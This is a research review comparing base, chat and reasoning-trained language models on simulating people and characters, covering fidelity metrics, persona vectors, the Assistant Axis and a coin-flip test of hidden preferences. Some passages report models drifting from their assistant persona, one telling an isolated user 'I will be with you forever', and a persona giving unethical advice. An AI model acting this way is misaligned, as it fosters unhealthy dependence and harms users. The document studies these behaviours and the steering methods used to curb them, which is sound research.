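To separate the weak claim from its rival, a test should compare a chat model with the base model it came from. Without the base model's result, we can't tell what post-training could have preserved. Testing copies saved between stages of post-training can also show where fidelity changed. Jun and colleagues used this method to trace OLMo's loss of fidelity to immoral characters to the DPO stage. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* compares seven pairs of base and chat models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on how well they continue a human speaker's side of a conversation.

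Differences in prompts can confound even a matched comparison. In that study, the base models received only the conversation to continue, while the chat models were also told to simulate the user, so some of the difference between them might come from that instruction. A cleaner design would give both models both kinds of prompt.

The test should also measure distributional fidelity, which is how closely the spread of a model's replies matches the spread of real people's replies. Suppose 100 people fit a certain profile, and 60 would accept an invitation while 40 would decline. A model that accepts every time is in character every time, so a judge who scores each reply separately will find no fault. A good simulator of these people should decline in about 40% of runs.

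One such measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to text. If its distribution matches that of human speakers, it should find what they actually said about as surprising as its own replies. For an utterance u in context c, the difference is

gap = average over human replies of −log P(u | c) − average over the model's replies of −log P(u | c)

A large positive gap means the model assigns a lower probability to human speech than to its own. A gap of zero is necessary for a perfect match but not sufficient, because two quite different distributions can have the same averages. The study therefore also uses MAUVE, which groups human and model replies by meaning and compares how each set is spread over the groups. A model scores lower if it neglects things people say or says things they rarely say. The highest score, 1, means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable.

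A poor result on these measures would not by itself refute the weak claim. In the mixture of speakers, post-training may have changed only P(k | c), the probability of each speaker given the context, so that one voice dominates. Replies would then vary less even if the model could still simulate every other speaker well. To test this, researchers could include enough of one person's writing in the prompt to leave little doubt about who is speaking. If the chat model still did much worse than its base model, post-training would more likely have damaged its ability to simulate that person.

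Finally, the test should cover behaviour that post-training had no reason to teach. *The persona selection model* describes a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business, offered to deliver a customer's order in person, and claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie. No developer would have rewarded that claim, but a human shopkeeper might make it, so it fits a model that still draws on human characters. However, anecdotes like this are weak evidence because people remember the striking ones.

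An experiment can give better evidence if researchers fix the prediction in advance. *The persona selection model* also cites a case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and the model then said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. If the model treats the old names as evidence about who is speaking, we would expect this answer. We would have much less reason to expect it from a role-play skill built from rewarded replies, although the model might simply associate old words with old facts. Researchers could test that alternative by checking whether the model also adopts the opinions and manners of the period, and whether the base model changes similarly after the same training.

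## How do base, chat and reasoning-trained models compare?

Chat models usually play characters better than the base models they came from when a judge marks how well each reply fits a profile. Base models usually do better when researchers check whether many replies vary as real people's do. Both results can hold because a model can match every profile it receives and still show far less variety than people do.

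### Chat models fit the profile better

In a 2025 test that included two base models and their chat versions, Shin and colleagues had GPT-4o score replies sentence by sentence for a personality trait. For Llama 3 8B, 41% of the base model's sentences fell in the target band, compared with 65% of the chat model's. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 41% and 58%. Both chat versions were also more consistent, within a reply and from one reply to the next.

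The base models' scores are close to what a model would get by ignoring its character altogether. The 15 characters divide equally into people who are high, middling and low in a trait, and each sentence falls into one of three matching bands. If a model wrote in the same way whatever the prompt, with shares h, m and l of its sentences in the three bands, its average accuracy would be

(h + m + l) / 3 = 1/3

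The base version of Llama covered about 12% of the distance from that floor to a perfect score, and the chat version covered about 48%.

A base model might score this low because it cannot portray an introvert, or because it has learned only to continue documents and does not treat "You are introverted. Write an essay" as an instruction. Shin and colleagues' other figures are more consistent with the second explanation. In essays, only 50% of the base Llama's sentences revealed enough about personality for GPT-4o to score them, compared with 68% of the chat version's. In interviews, the shares were 61% and 95%. The accuracy score excludes unscorable sentences, so they do not lower it directly, but a model that strays from the task this often has probably not taken up the character in its other sentences either. The comparison therefore mixes skill at portrayal with skill at following instructions.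 A fairer one would give the base model a document to continue, such as the first page of an introvert's diary.

Scores also vary widely between characters, even when the average is high. When GPT-4o wrote social media posts as a conscientious person, 98% of its sentences matched the character. The figure was 15% for a careless person and 3% for someone neither open nor close-minded. Shin and colleagues suspect that preference training has steered chat models towards socially desirable traits. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base version, so nobody outside the company can check whether it plays careless people any better.

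### Base models predict people better

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, which Minwoo Kang and colleagues published in September 2026, drops the assigned character and asks what a real person would say next. The models continued conversations from five collections:

- Reddit, with threads between members of the public;
- WildChat and LMSYS, with people's conversations with chatbots;
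- MultiWOZ, in which people arrange bookings and outings in Cambridge;
- DialOp, in which two people plan a trip.

Each model wrote eight versions of the human speaker's next message. The full results cover six of the study's seven pairs of models. The post-trained versions of the two Qwen3 models are reasoning-trained.

One measure is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of T tokens it is

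exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | everything before it) )

A perplexity of 13 means the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, the same as in a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. For four of the pairs on Reddit, the table compares the perplexity of people's replies with that of the model's own replies. The two perplexities should be about equal.

| Model | Human replies, base | Human replies, post-trained | Own replies, base | Own replies, post-trained |
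|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 23.2 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning-trained) | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

After post-training, Qwen2.5 14B has a perplexity of about 3 on its own text and 32 on real people's replies, where perplexity is the equivalent number of equally likely choices for each token. Post-training made human replies harder to predict for all six pairs of base and post-trained models on all five collections.

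The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity, yet on Reddit every base model's own replies were more surprising to it than people's. Mistral Small's gap was proportionally wider before post-training than after, when people's replies were the more surprising ones. Random sampling may explain the base models' result, because it sometimes picks an unlikely token and the text then gets odder. The base models may also have been trained on some of the Reddit threads. Qwen3's 86.0 may be partly due to its reasoning training, because the model learned to produce reasoning before a reply and human messages start without it.

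The other main measure, MAUVE, compares how human and model replies are spread over groups of similar meaning. Its maximum is 1. These are the results for the three pairs with more than ten billion parameters.

| Collection | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.50 to 0.87 |
| LMSYS | 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 to 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.75 |
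| DialOp | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.08 to 0.49 |

The 0.95 to 0.97 that Kang and colleagues emphasise holds for these larger models on the first three collections. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS as a base model. No base model came close to matching people who were working through a practical task. The base version still beat its post-trained counterpart in 28 of the 30 comparisons, and both exceptions were Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ.

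MAUVE takes one reply from each conversation, so a model could score well even if it always gave the same reply in a given conversation. To catch this, Kang and colleagues also estimated how many distinct replies each model produced in eight attempts at the same message. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen3 14B produced about 6.3 and the reasoning-trained version 3.3. For Qwen2.5 14B, the base version produced 6.4 and the chat version 4.1. Reasoning training therefore looks worst on this measure and on perplexity, although the reasoning-trained Qwen3 scored 0.87 on MAUVE for WildChat, far above the 0.50 of Qwen2.5's chat version. There is no human figure for variety to compare these results with, because each real person sent only one message, and more variety isn't necessarily better, since a model that wrote gibberish would also score high.

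None of these measures checks whether a message makes sense. In one WildChat conversation, a user had just asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4, and the user's real next message was "What version are you". The base version of Mistral Small wrote "How can we make you the me?" The chat version wrote "What can you do?", which is a much more plausible message from a person. Distributional fidelity is a property of the whole set of replies, so a set can have it even if some of the replies are bad.

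Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models wander, and they propose having a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model pick one, unedited. With Qwen3 14B choosing among base models' candidates, MAUVE stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 on the first three collections. When it chose among its own candidates, the Reddit score fell to 0.73. Post-training seems to have changed what the model writes much more than its ability to recognise a suitable reply.

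### Too much character

One conversation in DialOp shows how a model can follow its profile closely and still not behave like a person. The model plays a traveller with a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other speaker opens by asking how the traveller is doing. The real person said "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." and the base model wrote almost the same. The chat model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

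Kang and colleagues' automatic annotator found an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of the listed wishes in each message from a chat model, compared with 0.9 in people's messages and 0.9 to 1.2 in base models'. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to phrasing, because chat models repeat the wording of the list, which the annotator detects more easily than base models' paraphrases. In this example, the chat model also gives its requirements at the wrong time, listing them in reply to "how are you?", which people rarely do.

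A fidelity judge might well prefer the chat model's reply, which includes two facts from the profile, to small talk that includes none. CharacterBench, for example, gives its top mark for boundary consistency only to replies that show the profile's limits. Post-training may therefore raise fidelity scores partly by making models display more of the profile in their replies.

Chat models come closer to people than their base versions do in some comparisons of this kind. For MultiWOZ, Kang and colleagues had a classifier label what each message does, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks. They measured how far the mix of labels was from the human one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Post-training brought Qwen2.5 14B closer to people, from 0.175 to 0.119, and Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B improved by similar amounts. Llama 3.1 8B got worse, going from 0.198 to 0.265.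 Booking a table involves a small set of predictable moves, which may suit a model whose responses have become predictable. The order of the moves is harder to match. On sequences of three labels, Qwen2.5 14B was barely closer to people than its base version, and the reasoning-trained Qwen3 14B was clearly further from people than its base version, at 0.389 against 0.331.

### When people disagree

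Surveys show how many people answer the same question, while a conversation records only one person's response. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of survey answers, including opinion polls, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. The prompt describes a group, such as American crowd workers, and the model predicts the share of the group that chose each option.

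The score compares the model's error with the error of someone who knows nothing and divides the group evenly among the options. If pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i and qᵢ is the model's figure, the error is

D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

and the score is

S = 100 · (1 − D / B)

where B is the average error of the even split over the whole dataset. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that is no better than the even split averages 0.

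In a dataset with two yes-or-no questions, people might split 95/5 on the first and 55/45 on the second. An even split is off by 0.45 and 0.05, so B, the average, is 0.25. A confident model that answers 90/10 to both questions is off by 0.05 on the first and scores 100 · (1 − 0.05/0.25) = 80. It is off by 0.35 on the second and scores 100 · (1 − 0.35/0.25) = −40.

| Model's answer | People split 95/5 | People split 55/45 | Average |
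|---|---|---|---|
| always 90/10 | 80 | −40 | 20 |
| always 50/50 | −80 | 80 | 0 |

The confident model scores higher overall, although it badly misrepresents a divided public. Its average would be negative if most of the questions were like the second one.

Real models show the same pattern. Among 45 models from 2025 or earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Ten models scored below zero. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and post-training lowered scores on the most divided questions. For a yes-or-no question, it stopped helping at a split of about 76/24. The correlation between disagreement and benefit was −0.94, but this was calculated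 from averages over many questions, and single questions vary much more.

Size matters as well. Post-training raised Qwen2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6 but lowered Qwen2.5 3B from 8.8 to −12.0.

The base and chat models did different tasks, which complicates these comparisons. Hu and colleagues read a base model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the option letters. They asked chat models to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, because chat models did much worse when scored on their own option probabilities, often far below zero. A base model therefore answers as a member of the group, while a chat model describes the group as a pollster might. The chat models' scores may depend a good deal on general knowledge. Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

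Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the gains from post-training from the losses. In their statistical model, post-training made answers less varied, which lowered scores by 1.74 points on average. With variety held constant, it raised scores by 6.46 points, which they attribute mostly to better instruction-following, so the net gain was 4.72 points. The 6.46 probably also includes the effect of a different task, because every chat model in the analysis stated percentages and no base model did.

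### Why rewards narrow the spread

The training objectives give a reason to expect this loss of variety. A model that learns by prediction pays a heavy penalty whenever people say something to which it gave almost no probability, so it does best to cover everything people say. Reinforcement learning pays for replies with high rewards. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the earlier model π₀, and the best a model can then do is to give reply y a probability

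π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take again the profile for which 60% of people would accept an invitation and 40% would decline, and suppose that the base model gets this right. If the reward for accepting is higher by 2β, the odds of accepting rise from 1.5 to 1.5 · e², or about 11, and the model now accepts 92% of the time. The raters need not object to people who stay at home. A steady mild preference for agreeable replies is enough.

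A base model trained further on human behavior can still do best on questions that divide people. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on choices people made in psychology experiments, showed this pattern and scored 8.5 on SimBench, up from the base model's 1.2. The ordinary chat version scored higher overall, at 16.6, but did best on questions where people agree.

The effect of a training stage can also depend on the measure. OLMo 3.1 lost much of its fidelity to immoral characters during DPO, but DPO raised the SimBench score of the older OLMo 2 32B from 11.3 to 19.8.

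### Does it help to think first?

Reasoning-trained models write out their thoughts before they answer, and a user can ask an ordinary chat model to do the same. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested both approaches with 24 models on six role-play benchmarks. Asking 17 chat models to reason first tended to raise their scores on RoleBench and InCharacter but lower them on the other four benchmarks, including CharacterEval. For example, Qwen2.5 72B fell from 62.9% to 48.8% on a multiple-choice test about characters' motives.

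Feng and colleagues offer two explanations for why reasoning can weaken role-play. In "attention diversion", the model has to solve a problem and play a part at once, and it plays the part less well. In "linguistic style drift", the character's speech picks up the orderly, formal style of the reasoning. In their example, the pirate Jack Sparrow hears that his boat has been stolen. Without reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo had him reply "Not stolen, mate—temporarily misplaced." With reasoning, it had him decide that the ship had gone off on an adventure and that he would steal her back. Feng and colleagues prefer the first reply, though the second is hardly formal and some readers might like it better.

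Both explanations are based on failures by a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues sampled 50 cases per benchmark in which reasoning had made the result worse. These cases can suggest how reasoning goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it helps.

The conclusion that reasoning-trained models are unsuitable for role-play is stronger than the results behind it justify. One of the cleaner comparisons is between Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

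| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | With R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval average (of 5) | 2.90 | 2.63 |
| Characters' motives (%) | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| SocialBench, character's knowledge, English (%) | 76.9 | 97.1 |
| SocialBench, character's style, English (%) | 63.7 | 87.8 |

The reasoning version wrote less convincing dialogue in Chinese but was much better at choosing the answer that suits an English-speaking character. The test format does not explain this pattern, because the question about motives is also multiple-choice.

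Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, accept Feng and colleagues' diagnosis and try to make the model reason in character. They first prompted a reasoning model to work through role-play dialogues with reminders of the character's emotions, experiences, standpoint and motives, and trained Llama 3 8B on the results. They then trained Llama to prefer factual reasoning in scenes that call for analysis and vivid, personal reasoning in those that call for storytelling. Character-R1 similarly rewards a model for focusing on the right aspect of the character. The table shows average CharacterBench scores out of 5.

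| Version of Llama 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|
| trained on role-play without reasoning | 3.19 |
| trained on a reasoning model's thoughts and replies | 3.57 |
| the same, with thinking switched off | 3.49 |
| the same, forced to think for longer | 3.05 |
| trained on role-aware reasoning | 3.69 |

The model with role-aware reasoning scored 0.50 higher than the model without reasoning. But the second model still scored 0.30 higher than the model without reasoning when its thinking was switched off, so most of the improvement probably came from learning from better replies. Ordinary thinking before the reply added another 0.08, and making the thoughts role-aware added 0.12.

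Forcing the model to think for longer lowered its score for behaving as the profile describes from 3.91 to 2.61 and raised its score for moral stability from 4.78 to 4.96. This resembles a return to the assistant persona, but the method, which inserts words like "wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop thinking, may simply have confused it.

The models in both studies are old, and newer results favour reasoning more in at least one respect. In Zhang's scenes from 2026, reasoning at length nearly stopped Claude Sonnet 5.5 from leaking what was said in a language the character did not know. Thinking probably helps here because working out what a character could have understood is a reasoning problem. Reasoning did not improve the portrayal of villains in Yi and colleagues' benchmark. It also made little difference to simulating crowds on SimBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8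 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget and o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more effort. These results suggest that thinking helps a model respect facts about its character but does little to help it capture the character's voice or the variety among people.

### One character or many

Post-training mostly makes models better at playing one described character, and it narrows the range of people they play when a description fits many. The narrower range might only mean that post-training has changed whom the model plays by default. If so, a model that answers yes in 90 runs out of 100 when told only that it is playing an American could still answer correctly for each of 100 Americans when given their full profiles. Its pooled answers would then match the group's.

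Two findings suggest that the loss goes further. When Hu and colleagues named more specific groups in the prompt, such as people of a certain age or religion, five leading models scored lower than they had for the general population on the same questions. The average drop was 1.3 to 4.6 points, and 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which such groups differ most, so the usual loss is probably smaller, but more detail about the person did not make the models more accurate. Similarly, when Shin and colleagues told GPT-4o outright that a person was careless, the posts it wrote still sounded conscientious or middling most of the time.

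However, chat models still know a lot about how people differ. They do far better on SimBench when they estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer than when Hu and colleagues use the probabilities the models assign to their own answers. A chat model can apparently report that a group is divided, yet give nearly every member the same opinion when it answers as one of them. This gives the weak claim mild support, since post-training has not erased what the model learned about people. But a pollster can predict a country's vote without being able to impersonate a voter, so accurate percentages do not show that the model can still simulate those people.

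## What do internal representations and text outside the assistant's turn add?

A chat model's replies may look the same whether it learned to play characters in pretraining or in post-training. Some researchers have therefore also studied the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for each token. Others have studied what the model writes outside the Assistant's turn, for instance when it has to continue the user's message.

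### A map of characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, while each played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Every character answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts. Lu and colleagues excluded replies in which an LLM judge found that the model had not taken on the role, then averaged each character's activations over the rest. This represented each character as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

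They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Depending on the model, four to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters. The main direction was much the same in all three models, running from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. When a model answered as its ordinary self, its activations lay almost at the reviewer and consultant end.

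This suggested a simple measure of how close a model is to its assistant persona. The Assistant Axis is the difference

a = average activations as the default Assistant − average activations when fully in character

and it points in roughly the same direction as the main direction of variation.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering the model, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the axis while the model writes. When they told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, its answers turned mystical. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply when a prompt assigned them a harmful character.

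A gentler method, activation capping, steps in only when the model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the vector of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3 units of v when the position is 2 and changes nothing when it is above 5. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

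None of those tests measured character fidelity. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information. With capping, it still accepted the role but steered the user towards legal alternatives, which was out of character. Capping makes a model safer, but it may also make it less convincing as a villain.

### Was the map there before post-training?

If the weak claim is right, base models already represent characters in much the same way as chat models. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the chat version's replies and found that the main directions in its representations were nearly identical to the chat version's. This shows that the base model can tell such characters apart, but not that it would produce them.

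Lu and colleagues ran a stronger test by adding the axis from chat models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while these completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis evidently represented something like a helpful professional before post-training, and Lu and colleagues think it became associated with being an AI later.

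Research on single traits gives similar results. Beckmann and Butlin recount that Chen and colleagues found "persona vectors" in 2025 by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait, such as sycophancy, with its activations when it was prompted to suppress that trait. *The persona selection model* reports that both prompts and further training move a model along these vectors, and takes this as a sign that training on new examples works somewhat like giving the model more context. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in pretraining still steer the finished chat model, and that post-training suppresses them mainly during DPO. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions were as easy to detect in the activations of base models as in those of chat models.

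Another way to compare the two stages is to break activations down into features, which are directions that often match a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version too. *The persona selection model* cites work by Minder and colleagues in which under 1% of features were new after post-training. The new features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the formatting of the dialogue.

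However, the post warns that reused features may be easier to interpret than features learned from scratch, which would lead researchers to find mostly reused ones and miss the others. Even a small percentage of features could have a large effect. In a dictionary of 65,000 features, 1% would be 650, and steering along a single direction was enough to make Qwen stop identifying as an AI.

Together, these results are better evidence for the weak claim than any fidelity score, because they show that particular representations remain after post-training and still influence what the model writes. They don't show that the model can still simulate every character as well as before. They provide little evidence for or against the strong claim, although the new features are evidence against its strictest form, in which post-training leaves the model a pure predictor of the kind of text it saw in pretraining.

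### A persona planted in pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from August 2026, describes an experiment that can show which part of pretraining the Assistant comes from, which comparing models before and after post-training cannot. From the start of pretraining, the researchers inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents. Each comment followed a special marker and was a first-person judgment of the document, often citing articles of a written constitution. Post-training then used the same marker to introduce the Assistant's replies.

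To test whether the Assistant drew on these comments, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article. On prompts that called for that article, the model still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. A model that hadn't seen the comments never cited the article.

A three-billion-parameter model trained on the comments also chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added material. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining did not produce this benefit. The benefit also depended on post-training conversations written in the planted persona's voice.

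This is direct evidence that the Assistant can inherit specific traits from a persona learned in pretraining. But the shared marker made the connection unusually easy, and remembering which article to cite is simpler than simulating a person. The evidence is also too limited to support the paper's conclusion that post-training cannot install values that pretraining did not teach. The models were small and were post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so preference optimisation or reinforcement learning might have installed such values.

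### Is the Assistant still there under a character?

A profile of Selene Orrick might replace the Assistant with Selene, or the Assistant might remain and play her. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for this difference in the features of Gemma 3 4B. The model replied to emotional messages as itself or as one of four assigned characters: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories about other characters. Danilov and colleagues filtered out features that were rare, were equally active in every setting or depended on the prompt's wording, then counted how many of the remaining features each pair of settings shared.

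| Settings compared | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and assigned characters | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Assigned characters and stories | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Much of what was active in the Assistant was also active when the model played assigned characters, but almost none of it was active for story characters. When Danilov and colleagues strengthened certain early features, the model interrupted its role-play to describe how it would play the part.

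This fits the idea of an Assistant who plays Selene, and it might help explain why a model's style shows through its characters. But Poppy and the Assistant answered nearly the same user messages, while the stories began with a different kind of request, so some of the shared features may be those a model needs to reply to someone. We also can't tell from the features whether an actor behind Poppy has aims of its own.

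*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal representations that reflects which of two tasks the Assistant prefers. Steering along this direction also controlled the choices of other personas. On average across six of them, the probability of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5% at one end of the steering range to about 95% at the other. In open-ended conversation, steering seemed to make an evil persona more evil.

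Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction of this kind that responds strongly to creative writing when the default Assistant is active, and to writing a phishing email when an evil persona is active. If an agent with fixed preferences controlled both personas, we might expect the direction to respond strongly to the same tasks in both. Its response changes with the persona, which is slight evidence for the strong claim, although other preferences could be represented somewhere the researchers did not look.

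### Drift in the other direction

Characters such as Lestat usually drift towards the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant can also drift away from its usual persona. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The chat models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, and moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI.

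The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the axis. Practical questions kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional confessions and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. In one conversation, Qwen told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever".

The broker character assigned to Qwen also moved back towards the Assistant as the user asked practical questions about ordinary investing. By the end, the model refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had readily given unethical advice earlier. This resembles what happened to Lestat and suggests that the content of a conversation contributes to drift, in addition to any fading of the profile.

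Drift in both directions favours the weak claim over a rebuilt skill. If post-training had only built a default and taught the model to return to it, emotional conversations should not draw the model away, whereas a mixture of speakers should move towards whichever speaker the conversation makes likely. The evidence isn't decisive, because post-training may also have rewarded warmth towards unhappy users. It also doesn't rule out a router, since a mechanism that selected personas to keep users engaged might well select a devoted companion.

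### Without the chat format

A chat model normally receives a conversation with formatting that marks who is speaking. *The persona selection model* reports that without this formatting, chat models continue text much as base models do. When given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued the sentence as part of a computer file, adding technical details about Python instead of writing a poem.

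This suggests that chat models can still continue many kinds of documents after post-training. It also counts against the shoggoth view, because a network with strong goals of its own might be expected to show them here. But the evidence is informal, and even an agent with such goals would have little to gain from the technical details of a file. Role-play researchers could use the same approach more systematically by giving a chat model a page of a novel to continue, without mentioning an Assistant, and scoring the characters.

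Even without the chat format, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully resemble a base model. When the text began a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, the model always changed the subject. A simple filter could explain this, and such a filter is compatible with the relaxed operating system view.

### The coin that favours harmless tasks

A stranger exception concerns the user's side of the conversation. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. If it lands heads, the task is to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and if tails, to write a program that works out how to poison a city's water supply most effectively. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result.

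When predicting the user's words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. *The persona selection model* reports that the chat model's predictions followed the Assistant's preferences across 50 versions of the prompt, which swapped the tasks and the sides of the coin. The base model usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the experiment in September with open models and 400 prompts. The prompts also varied the order of the tasks, so that a bias toward the word "heads" or the first task would cancel out. Nearly all the base models treated the coin as fair, but most of the chat models did not. Nguyen also asked six chat models directly which task they would rather do. The table gives their results, with probabilities converted from Nguyen's scale.

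| Chat model | Probability of the harmless outcome (%) | Correlation with the Assistant's stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79 | 0.57 |

The more strongly the Assistant rejected a harmful task, the more the coin tended to favour the alternative. Each correlation is based on only ten harmful tasks, but all six are positive, and the pooled correlation is 0.62. Larger models usually showed a stronger bias.

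In OLMo 3.1 32B, the bias appeared during DPO, when the probability of the harmless outcome rose to about 70%. Jun and colleagues found that the model also became worse at playing immoral characters at this stage. The two changes may be connected, because a general bias towards harmless outcomes could weaken the model's portrayal of villains without making it refuse more. A related OLMo model, whose DPO data compared strong and weak reasoning, never developed the bias, so testing how well it plays villains would help check this explanation.

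### Whose preference is it?

A pure predictor has no reason to predict that a fair coin will favour harmless tasks. Nguyen considers whether the models learned something about users in post-training, but safety training contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned from them should predict more such requests.

The bias also changes with the Assistant's character. After fine-tuning on reckless financial advice or dangerous sports advice, Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless outcome a probability of only 42% or 43%. The users in that training data made benign requests. In larger models, fine-tuning reduced the bias but did not reverse it.

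One possible explanation is that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text. *The persona selection model* presents this as the explanation the operating system view can give. This explanation leaves the strong claim mostly intact, because the preference still belongs to a character. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dumas describes the influence as more active, with the Assistant having some power over the simulator that produces it.

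The rival reading is that the network itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, which would contradict the strong claim. The post also mentions a narrative version, in which the model has learned to predict stories that generally go the way the Assistant would like. Nguyen concludes that the replication cannot show whether traits are leaking or the predictor is biased.

Even on the rival reading, the coin flip shows a preference but not a plan, so it falls short of full agency. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat models implicitly recognise text they wrote themselves and become more certain about what comes next. The paper suggests that such a model no longer merely predicts a character but treats its words as actions that shape what it will read later. This change might bring a model closer to agency, because recognising its own words would help an agent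 pursue a goal, but it doesn't show that the model has one.

The coin flip also complicates the weak claim. If the Assistant's preferences affect how the model represents the user, they may also affect how it represents other people, which could partly explain why the careless people GPT-4o portrayed sounded conscientious. The evidence is mixed. In a small test on one conversation, Beckmann and Butlin capped Qwen's activations only while it wrote replies. Its position on the Assistant Axis while it read the user's messages hardly changed, which suggests that the axis describes the user during those messages, not the Assistant.

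Nguyen proposes repeating the coin flip with models trained to have different characters, to see whether the bias follows the character. An easier version would assign a character to a model instead of training one. If the model is playing the sadistic king Joffrey when the user flips the coin, leakage from the active character should make the harmful task more likely. If the harmless task is still more likely, the preference must come from something that persists under the role, either the Assistant or the network itself.
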